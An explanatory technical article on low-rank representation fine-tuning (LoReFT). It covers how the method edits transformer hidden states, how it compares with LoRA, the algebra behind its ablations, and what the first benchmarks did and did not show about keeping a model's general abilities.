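# Low-rank representation fine-tuning and whether it preserves a language model's general abilities

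## Hidden states, fine-tuning and forgetting

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is a family of methods for adapting a trained language model to a new task. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in its original training. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and trains small functions that edit the vectors the model computes as it processes text. The paper *ReFT* (2024) introduced the family and its best-known member, LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), which changes each vector along only a few directions.

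Fine-tuning a language model for one task tends to make it worse at others. For example, a model fine-tuned to be a better medical assistant may follow instructions less reliably. Several researchers expect LoReFT to avoid most of this damage because it changes so little of the model. Few experiments have measured this directly, though, and their results depend heavily on what each one tested.

### From token to prediction

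Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The length of this vector, usually written d, ranges from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer, so in a 32-layer model the token "is" has 32 hidden states, plus its initial embedding.

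Layers change a vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now standard description: a residual stream runs through the model, and each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this to one token:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

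Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part, and f(l) is the output of its feed-forward part, which runs second and reads the stream after a(l) has been added. The residual stream at any point is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. "Hidden state" and "residual stream" name the same vector, as *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) makes explicit; the first term refers to its value at one layer and the second to the running sum. Elhage and colleagues also note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Outside edits persist in the same way, so if someone alters a hidden state after layer 10, layers 11 onward all read the altered vector.

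The feed-forward part works on each token separately, with the same weights at every position. It typically holds about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The model compares token i's query with the keys of the tokens up to and including i, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

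o_i = Σ α_ij v_j, summed over j ≤ i, with α_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k)

where d_k is the length of a key. The restriction to j ≤ i means that information flows forward only. "Is" can draw on "France", but "France" cannot draw on "is". A real layer runs many such attention operations side by side, which changes nothing here.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax, which attention also uses, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to give probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this last stage. The model picks a token, such as "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

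### The key-value cache

The model avoids reprocessing the whole text for each new token by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. This works because earlier tokens never draw on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. In a first pass over the prompt, called the prefill, the model fills the cache for all prompt tokens at once. It then generates one token at a time, computing a query, key and value for only the newest token and reading the earlier keys and values from the cache.

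An edit to a prompt token's hidden state reaches the answer through the cache. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes keys and values as linear projections of hidden states, k = W_K h and v = W_V h, with separate matrices at each layer. Suppose an edit changes the hidden state of "France" after layer 10. From layer 11 on, the model computes that token's keys and values from the edited vector and caches them, so every token it generates afterwards can use them. The edit runs once, during prefill, but can influence the whole answer. It doesn't change the hidden states of "The capital of" or those of "France" before the edit. The original LoReFT relies on the cache because it edits only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and none that the model generates.

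### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues training on examples of the new task and can change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the new weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original weights and ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so each new task requires storing another 175 billion numbers.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) was Hu and colleagues' answer to this cost, and it has become the usual benchmark for cheaper methods. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

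W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the developer chooses the rank r, usually a small number. In practice, a constant multiplies BA to set its strength. For any input vector x, the extra output BAx lies in the span of B's r columns, so the update can change the output in at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so training starts from the unmodified model.

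A square matrix with d = k = 4,096, a typical size in a seven-billion-parameter model, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices B and A together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 entries, or about 0.8% as many. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind once the data exceed the capacity of the small matrices.

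ReFT edits hidden states instead of weights. Each edit, called an intervention, consists of a trained function, a layer, and a set of token positions. After the model computes that layer's hidden states, the function replaces the ones at those positions, and the rest of the model runs on the result. LoRA cannot do this because these hidden states belong to the residual stream, a running sum with no weight matrix of its own to modify. A matrix changed by LoRA also processes every token that passes through it, in both the prompt and the answer, while an intervention acts directly only at its chosen layer and positions. In LoReFT, the function is a low-rank linear edit.

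### Forgetting, target gain and retention

Researchers call it forgetting when training on something new makes a neural network worse at what it could do before. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting, a term that dates from work on much smaller networks in the late 1980s. With language models, "forgetting" refers to two different measurements.

Forgetting can mean a drop on general benchmarks or a drop on tasks learned earlier in a series. To measure the first, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained a Llama 2 model on code or mathematics and then tested it on common-sense reasoning and school science questions. To measure the second, experimenters train a model on several tasks in turn and then retest it on the earlier ones. A method can do well on one measurement and badly on the other. For example, training a separate module for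 each task and always loading the right one prevents any forgetting across the series, but testing those tasks doesn't measure how each module affects the model's general knowledge.

Target gain is the model's score on its training task after training minus its score before. Retention is how much of its earlier performance on other tasks the model keeps. Studies measure retention with different tests. Biderman and colleagues used three multiple-choice benchmarks. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of parameter-efficient methods, averaged scores on tests of instruction following, factual recall and general reasoning. The two studies share no tests, so a five-point drop in one is not equivalent to a five-point drop in the other.

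Retention means little by itself, because a model that isn't fine-tuned at all keeps all its general abilities, and methods that train very little come close to this. Huang and colleagues tested one such method, VeRA, a very light relative of LoRA that trains only a few scaling vectors. After a Qwen2.5 model was trained on medical questions with VeRA, its general score was within a tenth of a point of where it started, but its medical score had fallen from 46 to 29. VeRA would rank near the top of the table on retention alone, even though it made the model much worse at the task it was trained on.

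Biderman and colleagues call it "trivial" that models which change less also forget less. They tested whether two methods trade learning against forgetting at different rates. For each method, they trained a separate model at each of several training lengths and plotted the models' target scores against their scores on the general tests, which gives a curve. If one method's curve lies above the other's, that method retains more for the same target gain. If both methods lie on the same curve, the one that seems to forget less has only stopped earlier along it.

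Even a comparison at equal target performance can mislead if it tests only one choice of settings. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared small models fine-tuned to equivalent accuracy with each method, and found that LoRA forgot less. When they varied LoRA's learning rate and scaling constant, accuracy on the target task barely changed, but forgetting varied a great deal, and at some settings LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. A result for LoRA or LoReFT therefore describes the method only at the settings tested.

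### The hypothesis

A smaller change, made to hidden states instead of weights, should disturb less of what the model could already do. Before ReFT existed, researchers had argued that LoRA should keep a model close to its starting point because it trains few parameters. The idea that editing hidden states instead of weights also helps preserve abilities is newer, and it did not come from ReFT's inventors. *ReFT* proposed that editing representations might be more powerful than updating weights, and its experiments measured gains on the target task.

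The claim about forgetting came from researchers who applied the method to sequences of tasks. Working with image models, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* that a LoReFT-style edit has bounded size and should therefore limit unintended drift. The bound exists but is weak, because it depends on the size of a learned quantity and doesn't stop training from making that quantity large. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *CRAFT*. They write that forgetting cannot occur in the weights if these are frozen, but that tasks sharing an intervention can still interfere with one another inside it. On this view, forgetting moves from the weights to the smaller intervention, where it may be easier to measure and control.

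The hypothesis is plausible because an edit in a handful of directions leaves the remaining thousands of directions of that hidden state unchanged, and a whole set of abilities might depend mostly on those. The main reason for doubt is that directions in the residual stream are scarce. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a lot of information has to share those dimensions. A direction that is useful for the new task may already carry something else. The edit also leaves the other directions unchanged only at the point where it is applied. The next layer takes the whole vector as input, and what it adds back can change any direction.

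### Switching the edit off, and leaving it on

People who say that ReFT "preserves the original model" can mean either of two things.

They may mean that one can get the original model back. This is true by construction, because no weight has changed and running the model without its interventions is running the original model. (The model does have to process the prompt afresh, because keys and values stored while the edit was on still carry its effects.) But LoRA is also reversible. Hu and colleagues describe two ways of using a trained adapter, which is a pair of matrices B and A. A developer can merge it by computing W + BA once and storing the result, and can later subtract BA to recover W, up to rounding error. Or the developer can keep the adapter as a separate term that the model includes or skips for each request. Unmerged adapters are in everyday use, and Schulman mentions that a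 single server can hold many of them in memory and run them side by side on one base model. Even full fine-tuning is reversible for anyone who kept a copy of the old weights, though that means storing a second model.

Or they may mean that the model keeps its other abilities while the edit is on, which the construction does not guarantee. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which counts ReFT among the methods for steering a model through its internal vectors, calls this property specificity and separates it from reversibility, the ability to undo the edit. It notes that researchers rarely evaluate reversibility because the answer is usually obvious, and it rates both LoRA and steering as reversible. It also rates steering as highly specific, meaning that it has little effect on unrelated behaviour, but this rating is a qualitative reading of earlier studies,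 most of them not about LoReFT. The paper warns that an edit aimed at one attribute can affect others that share directions with it.

Reversibility is enough for some uses. If a company can tell in advance which requests belong to the new task, it can send those through the edited model and the rest through the original, and retention hardly matters. But many requests need new and old skills in the same answer. For example, a user might ask a medically tuned model to explain a drug interaction in simple French, in under 100 words, and the edit has to be on for the whole answer. Researchers testing retention therefore have to run the general benchmarks with the interventions active and compare the results with those of LoRA and full fine-tuning at a similar gain on the target task.

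## How LoReFT edits a hidden state

LoReFT's formula comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers edit hidden states to find out what information the states hold and whether the network uses it. LoReFT uses the same kind of edit but trains it so that the model answers correctly on a new task.

### Swapping part of one hidden state for another

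Researchers can use an interchange intervention to test whether a network solves a problem with a certain simple algorithm. They run the network on one input, the source, and save part of its hidden state. Then they run it on another input, the base, and replace the same part of the hidden state with the saved one. If that part holds the result of some step in the algorithm, the output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind such tests is called causal abstraction.

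The test can fail just because the experimenter swapped the wrong part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If H₁ held the value of x₁, copying the source's H₁ into the base should produce "true", since both inputs would then count as 1. But the source's H₁ is 0.60 and the base's H₂ is 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false".

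This network's hidden state encodes the value of x₁ across both neurons, because it is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the network answers "true". Geiger and colleagues call this procedure a distributed interchange intervention.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues look for it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching (another name for interchange interventions) in a transformed basis. Each training example consists of a base, a source, and the output that the algorithm predicts after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make that output more likely, while the network's weights stay frozen. In one experiment,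 a network had to judge whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Swaps in the subspaces found by DAS had the predicted effect up to 100% of the time, compared with at most 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

A subspace that controls one output may also have other uses. In a BERT language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But it split almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the words, which could serve many purposes besides judging entailment. They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. When the hidden layer was very wide, DAS could still manipulate the output to some extent, so controlling a network through a subspace doesn't prove that the network relied on that subspace.

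### Replacing the source with a learned value

If the swap involves only a few directions, there is no need to write out the whole rotation. *ReFT* gives the distributed interchange intervention as

DII(b, s, R) = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where b and s are the hidden states of the base and the source at the same layer and position. Each has d numbers. R is a matrix with r rows of length d, and its rows are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Rb is a list of r numbers saying how far the base extends along each row, and Rs is the same for the source. The formula takes out the base's values along these directions and puts in the source's. Multiplying by Rᵀ turns the r differences back into a vector of length d.

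LoReFT does away with the source input. Instead of running the model on a second text, it calculates the replacement values from the very state it is editing:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the hidden state to edit, W is a learned matrix of the same shape as R, and b now stands for the bias, a learned list of r numbers. R determines which directions the edit changes, and W and b determine the new values along those directions.

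Two lines of algebra show what the formula guarantees. Because the rows of R are orthonormal, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, and therefore

RΦ(h) = Rh + (Wh + b − Rh) = Wh + b

So the values along the chosen directions become Wh + b. If v is any vector perpendicular to every row of R, then v · Φ(h) = v · h, so the edit leaves h unchanged in the remaining d − r directions.

The developer chooses r before training. LoReFT inherits this limitation from DAS, which also needs a manual search for the right number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number, but LoReFT uses a fixed one.

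### A worked example

Take a hidden state with three numbers and an edit of rank 1:

h = (1, 2, 3), R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = (0, 0, 1), b = −0.5

1. The current value along R is Rh = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
2. The new value is Wh + b = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.
3. The difference is 0.3, so the edit adds 0.3 × R = (0.18, 0.24, 0).
4. The edited state is (1.18, 2.24, 3).

The edit doesn't change the component of h along (0.8, −0.6, 0), a direction at right angles to R. That component is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 before the edit and 0.944 − 1.344 = −0.4 after it. The third number in h also stays at 3.

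The edit moves the hidden state along one direction but changes two of its three numbers. In a real model, a rank-1 edit usually changes all of the several thousand numbers in a hidden state, because the learned direction is unlikely to line up with individual coordinates.

The edit also depends on its input. If the third number of h were 0 instead of 3, the new value along R would be −0.5, and the edited state would be (−0.62, −0.16, 0). The same intervention pushes the original state forwards along R and this one backwards. A steering vector, a fixed vector added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, would push both by the same amount.

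An edit like this can destroy information. The state (1.6, 2.8, 3) differs from h only along R, where its value is 3.2. W uses only the third number, so the new value is again 2.5 and the edited state is again (1.18, 2.24, 3). Later layers therefore cannot distinguish the two original states at this token. If the model needed that difference for something else, it can recover it only from other tokens, or from keys and values that it computed for this token before the edit. W could preserve the old value by also using the value along R. (With W = R and b = 0, the edit does nothing.) But the training loss favours such a W only if it helps on the new task.

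### Choosing positions and layers

Each intervention applies one function Φ to the hidden states at chosen positions in one layer. A ReFT method is any set of interventions in which no two edit the same position at the same layer. This definition also covers some older techniques, such as activation addition, which applies Φ(h) = h + c·a at every position of one layer, where a is a fixed vector and c is its strength.

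LoReFT edits hidden states at the first p tokens of the prompt (the prefix) and the last s tokens (the suffix), where the developer chooses p and s. With p = s = 2, it edits the prompt "The capital of France is" at "The", "capital", "France" and "is", but not at "of". If a prompt is shorter than p + s tokens, the prefix and suffix are each limited to about half the prompt so that they don't overlap.

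The developer also decides whether to tie the parameters. In the tied variant, one function edits all the chosen positions in a layer. In the untied variant, each position has its own function, according to the formula in *ReFT*. But in its accompanying advice, *ReFT* describes tying the prefix to the suffix and notes that this halves the number of parameters. That would be true if the untied variant had two functions per layer, one for the prefix and one for the suffix, and the parameter counts below support this reading.

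### Training on a frozen model

LoReFT uses the ordinary loss for language models, the cross-entropy:

−Σ log p_Φ(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1)), summed over the tokens of the answer

where x is the prompt, y is the correct answer, and p_Φ is the probability that the model assigns with the interventions switched on. In each training step, the model reads a prompt and its correct answer with the edits active. At each place in the answer, the loss is high if the model gave the correct next token a low probability. The training program then computes how the loss would change with each number in R, W and b. This calculation runs backwards through the frozen layers above the edit, but the program updates only R, W and b.

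An ordinary update would stop the rows of R from being orthonormal. The inventors' software library, pyreft, avoids this by using PyTorch's orthogonal parametrisation, as shown in code quoted in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Loading ReFT for Llama3 model after fine-tuned with ReFT combined with LoRA*. The library trains a set of unconstrained numbers and builds R from them as a product of Householder reflections. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the rows of R are orthonormal whatever values the numbers take.

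For classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, *ReFT* also trains a small classifier that takes the first token's final hidden state as input. The parameter percentages it reports for these tasks exclude the classifier.

The loss measures only the answers to the training prompts. It has no term for how the model handles other text or for the size of the edit. Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks parameters towards zero, could keep W somewhat smaller. But when Wu, Arora and their colleagues searched for good settings on LLaMA-7B, they found that LoReFT worked best with zero weight decay.

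DAS also trains on a frozen network, but it always takes its replacement values from a hidden state that the network produced for some source input. LoReFT computes them as Wh + b, which can give a value that the unedited model never produces along the edited direction.

### From the prompt to the answer

The original LoReFT edits the hidden states of prompt tokens only, and these edits affect the answer through the key-value cache. An edit to the last prompt token also affects the answer more directly, because the model uses that token's final hidden state to predict the first token of the answer.

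LoReFT edits the hidden states of prompt tokens, never those of generated tokens. If it edits only the output of layer 10, the generated tokens' hidden states through that layer exactly match what the unedited model would compute for the same text. They can differ from layer 11 on, where attention uses keys and values computed from the edited prompt states.

An edit after the final layer can affect only the first token of the answer, and only if it is made to the last token of the prompt, because no later layer computes keys and values from it. In a configuration that edits every layer, the final layer's edits to all other prompt tokens therefore have no effect.

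LoReFT's inventors hadn't expected edits to only the prompt tokens' hidden states to work so well for long answers. *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), their online introduction, suggests that putting the first few tokens into the right state may be enough. Editing only prompt tokens also adds little delay: with rank-8 edits to the last prompt token at ten layers of LLaMA-7B, they found that generating 256 tokens took about 0.05 seconds longer.

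### Counting parameters

R and W each contain r × d numbers and b contains r, so one intervention has

2rd + r

parameters. At rank 8 and a width of 4,096 this comes to 65,544. With one such function at each of the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, the total is 2,097,408, or 0.031% of the model's 6.74 billion weights. That is the percentage *ReFT* reports for LoReFT on this model. LoRA trained 0.826% in the same comparison.

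DiReFT, a simpler relative of LoReFT, has the same number of parameters per intervention. Its best settings for LLaMA-7B were rank 16 at eight layers with untied parameters, and *ReFT* also reports its size as 0.031% of the model's parameters. That percentage is consistent with two functions per layer, which again gives 8 × 2 × 131,088 = 2,097,408 parameters. A separate function for each of the 22 edited positions would have made the total 11 times as large.

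LoReFT can use very few parameters. In one demonstration, its inventors used five examples to train a single rank-4 intervention on the last prompt token at layer 15 of a Llama 2 chat model. The intervention had 32,772 parameters and took less than 30 seconds to train. The smallest LoReFT intervention on a model of this width has rank 1 and 8,193 parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) points out that this is still about twice the size of a steering vector.

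At the same rank r and width, a LoReFT intervention has r more parameters than a LoRA update to one square matrix, because of its bias term. LoReFT still has fewer parameters in total because it uses a lower rank or is applied at fewer places in the model.

### Does orthonormality matter?

DiReFT drops both the orthonormal rows and the subtraction of the old value:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are unconstrained r × d matrices. The formula resembles LoRA's, but it is applied to a hidden state at chosen positions instead of to a weight matrix. This variant is faster to train than LoReFT. *ReFT* compares it with LoReFT and several other variants on arithmetic word problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four datasets and three training runs.

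| Edit function | What it drops from LoReFT | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | nothing | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h) | orthonormal rows | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | subtraction | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) (DiReFT) | both | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | Wh | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| h + Rᵀb | Wh and subtraction | 31.3 | 39.5 |

Dropping only the orthonormality or only the subtraction makes no clear difference, since scores vary by about half a point from run to run. Dropping Wh has a large effect. The variant in the last row adds the same vector to every state, as a steering vector does, and scores about ten points below LoReFT on both models. (The two variants without Wh also have only half as many parameters.) Letting the edit depend on the hidden state therefore helps most.

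Algebra explains why the other changes matter so little. One can remove the subtraction by defining W′ = W − R, which turns LoReFT's formula into h + Rᵀ(W′h + b). Since W is free to take any value, both formulas describe exactly the same set of edits. The orthonormality is just as dispensable. One can write any W₂ as AR, where R has orthonormal rows and A is a small r × r matrix, and then move A into the other factor:

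W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) = Rᵀ(AᵀW₁h + Aᵀb)

So LoReFT and DiReFT can make exactly the same edits, and they can differ only in which edit training arrives at. DiReFT's lower score may not reflect even that difference, because DiReFT ran with its own settings, including different layers, while all the other variants used LoReFT's settings.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent gap in *Beyond Parameter Finetuning*, which adapted graph neural networks. These models classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. LoReFT beat DiReFT by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points on all four datasets where the researchers compared the two. They take this as evidence that the orthogonal projection and the subtraction help. DiReFT lacks both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Given the algebra above, any real advantage must come from easier training. Neither study's ablation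 measured retention.

The orthogonality constraint on R matters for the hypothesis that LoReFT spares a model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues say that they impose it to prevent excessive deviation from the pretrained representations, but it can't do that by itself, because it fixes the length of R's rows without limiting the size of W and b. The low rank of the edit, rather than orthogonality, protects the directions outside the subspace, and DiReFT's edit is low-rank too.

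Orthonormal rows make it easy to divide a subspace into parts that don't overlap. LoReFT's inventors split a rank-8 intervention into two groups of four directions. They trained one group to continue English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions in English. With both groups active, LLaMA-7B answered English questions in German, although the inventors showed only a couple of sample answers. Each group writes to its own directions, so neither overwrites the other during the edit, but later layers can mix them.

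### Five meanings of "minimal"

LoReFT's inventors write that it "intervenes on representations minimally", and they explain this by the small number of parameters at rank 1. Others have taken the idea much further. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which used ReFT to edit what a model knows about single concepts, describes the orthogonal subspace as "ensuring that there is nothing else that is influenced by the edit". The formula guarantees no such thing, and it helps to separate five properties that an edit might have:

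- few trained parameters;
- low rank;
- few edited positions;
- small size, meaning that the edited state is close to the original one;
- little change in the model's output.

The developer chooses the number of parameters, the rank and the positions before training starts. The size of the edit and the change in output depend on the parameter values learned in training.

Because R has orthonormal rows, the length of a LoReFT edit equals the length of Wh + b − Rh. In the worked example, this was 0.3 and h has a length of 3.7, so the edit moved the state by about 8% of its length. If b were 10 instead of −0.5, the new value along R would be 13, and the edit would have a length of 10.8, nearly three times that of h. The number of parameters, the rank and the position would stay the same.

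Low-rank edits can be large in practice, at least with steering vectors, where the experimenter sets the strength by hand. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports pushes along a single direction that ranged from less than 0.4 to about 1.9 times the length of the hidden state. Their effect did not grow in proportion to their size. The model rescales the hidden state to a standard length just before its output, so the effect of a push applied directly before this step depended only on its strength relative to the rest of the state, and it levelled off as the push grew. When the push was applied in earlier layers, the layers after it processed the altered state, and very large pushes produced states far outside the model's normal range.

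Trained LoReFT edits can also be too small. *RolloutFaith* (2026) compared such edits with a reference correction in visual world models, which predict what a game or scene will look like next. In one setting, the LoReFT edits helped little. Changing their direction to match the reference closed only part of the gap, and most of the improvement came from also matching its length. In another setting, the edits were long enough but did harm because their direction was wrong. These were not language models, but the edits used the same formula, in which training determines both length and direction.

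A method has to be designed to keep its edits small. *LEACE* (2023) does this for concept erasure, which removes a concept such as gender from hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect it. LEACE uses the linear edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited states. That edit is generally not an orthogonal projection, so making an edit orthogonal does not ensure that it changes the states as little as possible. *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (2025) instead multiplies LoReFT's edit by a gate, a value computed from the hidden state that sets the edit's strength.

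A small edit can also have a large effect. In the two-neuron network described earlier, the input (1, 1) gives a sum of 1.88, just above the threshold of 1.8. Lowering H₁ by 0.1 flips the answer to "false". But adding 5 to H₁ and subtracting 5 from H₂ leaves the answer unchanged, although that edit is about 70 times as large. The effect depends on how strongly the rest of the network responds to the direction of the edit.

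For a language model, researchers often measure the change in output by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities p of the original model and those of the edited model, p_Φ:

KL = Σ p log(p / p_Φ), summed over the vocabulary

It is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as they diverge. It can measure retention only if it is computed on text unrelated to the training task, since the developer may want a large divergence on the task itself.

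A memorisation test in *ReFT* is the clearest demonstration that a tiny LoReFT edit can completely change a model's output. The edit had rank 1 and was applied at one layer, to the last token of a short, meaningless prompt. Removing Wh left the edit with only 4,097 parameters for LLaMA-7B. After 1,000 training passes over a single example, the model recited the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without error when given the prompt. This worked at most of the model's layers.

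Most of that text must have come from the frozen weights, because the model had probably seen the book in its original training. When the experimenters replaced the text with random tokens, the model could reproduce no more than 128 of them. So the edit mainly triggered something the model could already do. This is an extreme case because the training aimed at one fixed output, and the experimenters didn't report how large the edit was. Still, it shows that neither the parameter count, the rank, nor the number of edited positions usefully limits how much the output can change.

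The subspace may also overlap with directions that other behaviour depends on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses LoReFT's formula to learn new tasks, but notes that the formula doesn't prevent an edit from moving a hidden state along directions that help determine whether a model refuses harmful requests. It therefore adds a separate mechanism to protect those directions.

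## The first LoReFT benchmarks and what they did not measure

*ReFT* tested LoReFT on commonsense questions, arithmetic word problems, instruction following and sentence classification. The models ranged from RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, to LLaMA-13B. The paper reports that LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction following, did worse on arithmetic, and came close to it on classification.

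| Test | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (8 datasets) | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 | 78.1 | – |
| | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | – |
| | Llama-2 7B | 81.8 | 77.6 | 79.7 | – |
| | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | 85.2 | – |
| Arithmetic (4 datasets) | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | – | – |
| | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 | – | – |
| Instruction following (win rate) | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | – | 80.9 |
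| Classification (GLUE, 8 datasets) | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | – | 85.6 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | – | 88.6 |

DoRA refines LoRA by training the length and direction of weight vectors separately. It trains about as many parameters as LoRA.

### Commonsense questions

The commonsense training set, Commonsense170K, pools questions from eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as everyday physics, social situations and school science. The model must choose an answer without first writing out any reasoning. LoReFT's inventors trained models on the pooled questions, tested them on each dataset's own test set, and averaged the scores over three training runs.

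A large part of LoReFT's lead comes from HellaSwag, a dataset where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. LoReFT on LLaMA-7B scored 93.1 on it, against 78.1 for LoRA and 84.8 for DoRA. On the other seven datasets, LoReFT's lead averages 4.1 points over LoRA and 1.2 over DoRA.

LoReFT was also trained for six passes over the data, compared with three for LoRA and DoRA. When its inventors reran it with three passes and the same number of updates as DoRA, its average on LLaMA-7B fell only from 80.2 to 79.5, so the extra training explains little of its lead.

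### Arithmetic word problems

For arithmetic, the models were trained on Math10K, a set of word problems with worked solutions written by a language model. They learned to write out their steps before the answer (chain-of-thought reasoning), but only the final answer was scored.

LoReFT's shortfall on LLaMA-7B came mainly from GSM8K, a set of school math problems that take several steps each, where it scored 26.0 against LoRA's 37.5. It trailed LoRA by about three points on MAWPS and five on SVAMP, which have simpler problems. LoReFT scored higher on AQuA, 21.4 to 18.9, but AQuA's questions have five options, so both scores are close to the 20 expected from guessing.

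Badly chosen settings are an unlikely cause, because the inventors chose LoReFT's settings by testing its performance on 300 GSM8K training problems held back for this purpose. LoReFT also had enough training. It was trained for 12 passes over the data, and its average was lower, at 39.3, with only three passes.

LoReFT's inventors suggest two reasons, harder problems and longer answers. LoReFT edits only prompt tokens, so as the answer grows, the model can draw on more unedited tokens. They write that greater length "necessarily reduces the effect of the intervention", but they didn't test this.

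Length can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did well on another task with long answers. Its inventors used it to train Llama-2 7B, a model without instruction training, on Ultrafeedback, a collection of instructions with good responses. GPT-4 compared each of the model's answers with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and preferred LoReFT's answer 85.6% of the time. With 1,000 training examples, about a sixty-fourth of the data, LoReFT reached 81.9%, slightly above what LoRA and full fine-tuning reached with all of it. In the memorisation test described earlier, an edit to one prompt token also determined the next 2,048 tokens.

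The two tasks may need different things from an edit. A helpful answer may depend mostly on starting with the right aim and style, whereas one wrong step ruins an arithmetic solution. The arithmetic shortfall was also smaller on the larger model, at 1.5 points on LLaMA-13B compared with 4.3 on LLaMA-7B.

### Choosing better tokens to edit

One possible fix is to edit different tokens. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRFT, which keeps LoReFT's formula but chooses positions by how information flows through the model. It selects tokens that attend mostly to themselves and tokens that many later tokens attend to. CRFT edits 14 positions per layer, as many as LoReFT does when it edits the first seven and last seven tokens of a prompt.

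The chat version of Llama-2 7B scored 14.6 on GSM8K before training. After training on GSM8K, it scored 29.0 with LoReFT and between 29.6 and 32.8 with CRFT, depending on the rule for selecting positions. LoRA reached 36.7 at rank 8 and 38.5 at rank 64. Choosing better positions therefore closed at most half of the gap between LoReFT and rank-8 LoRA, and the 32.8 is slightly inflated because it is the best of 12 variants on the test set.

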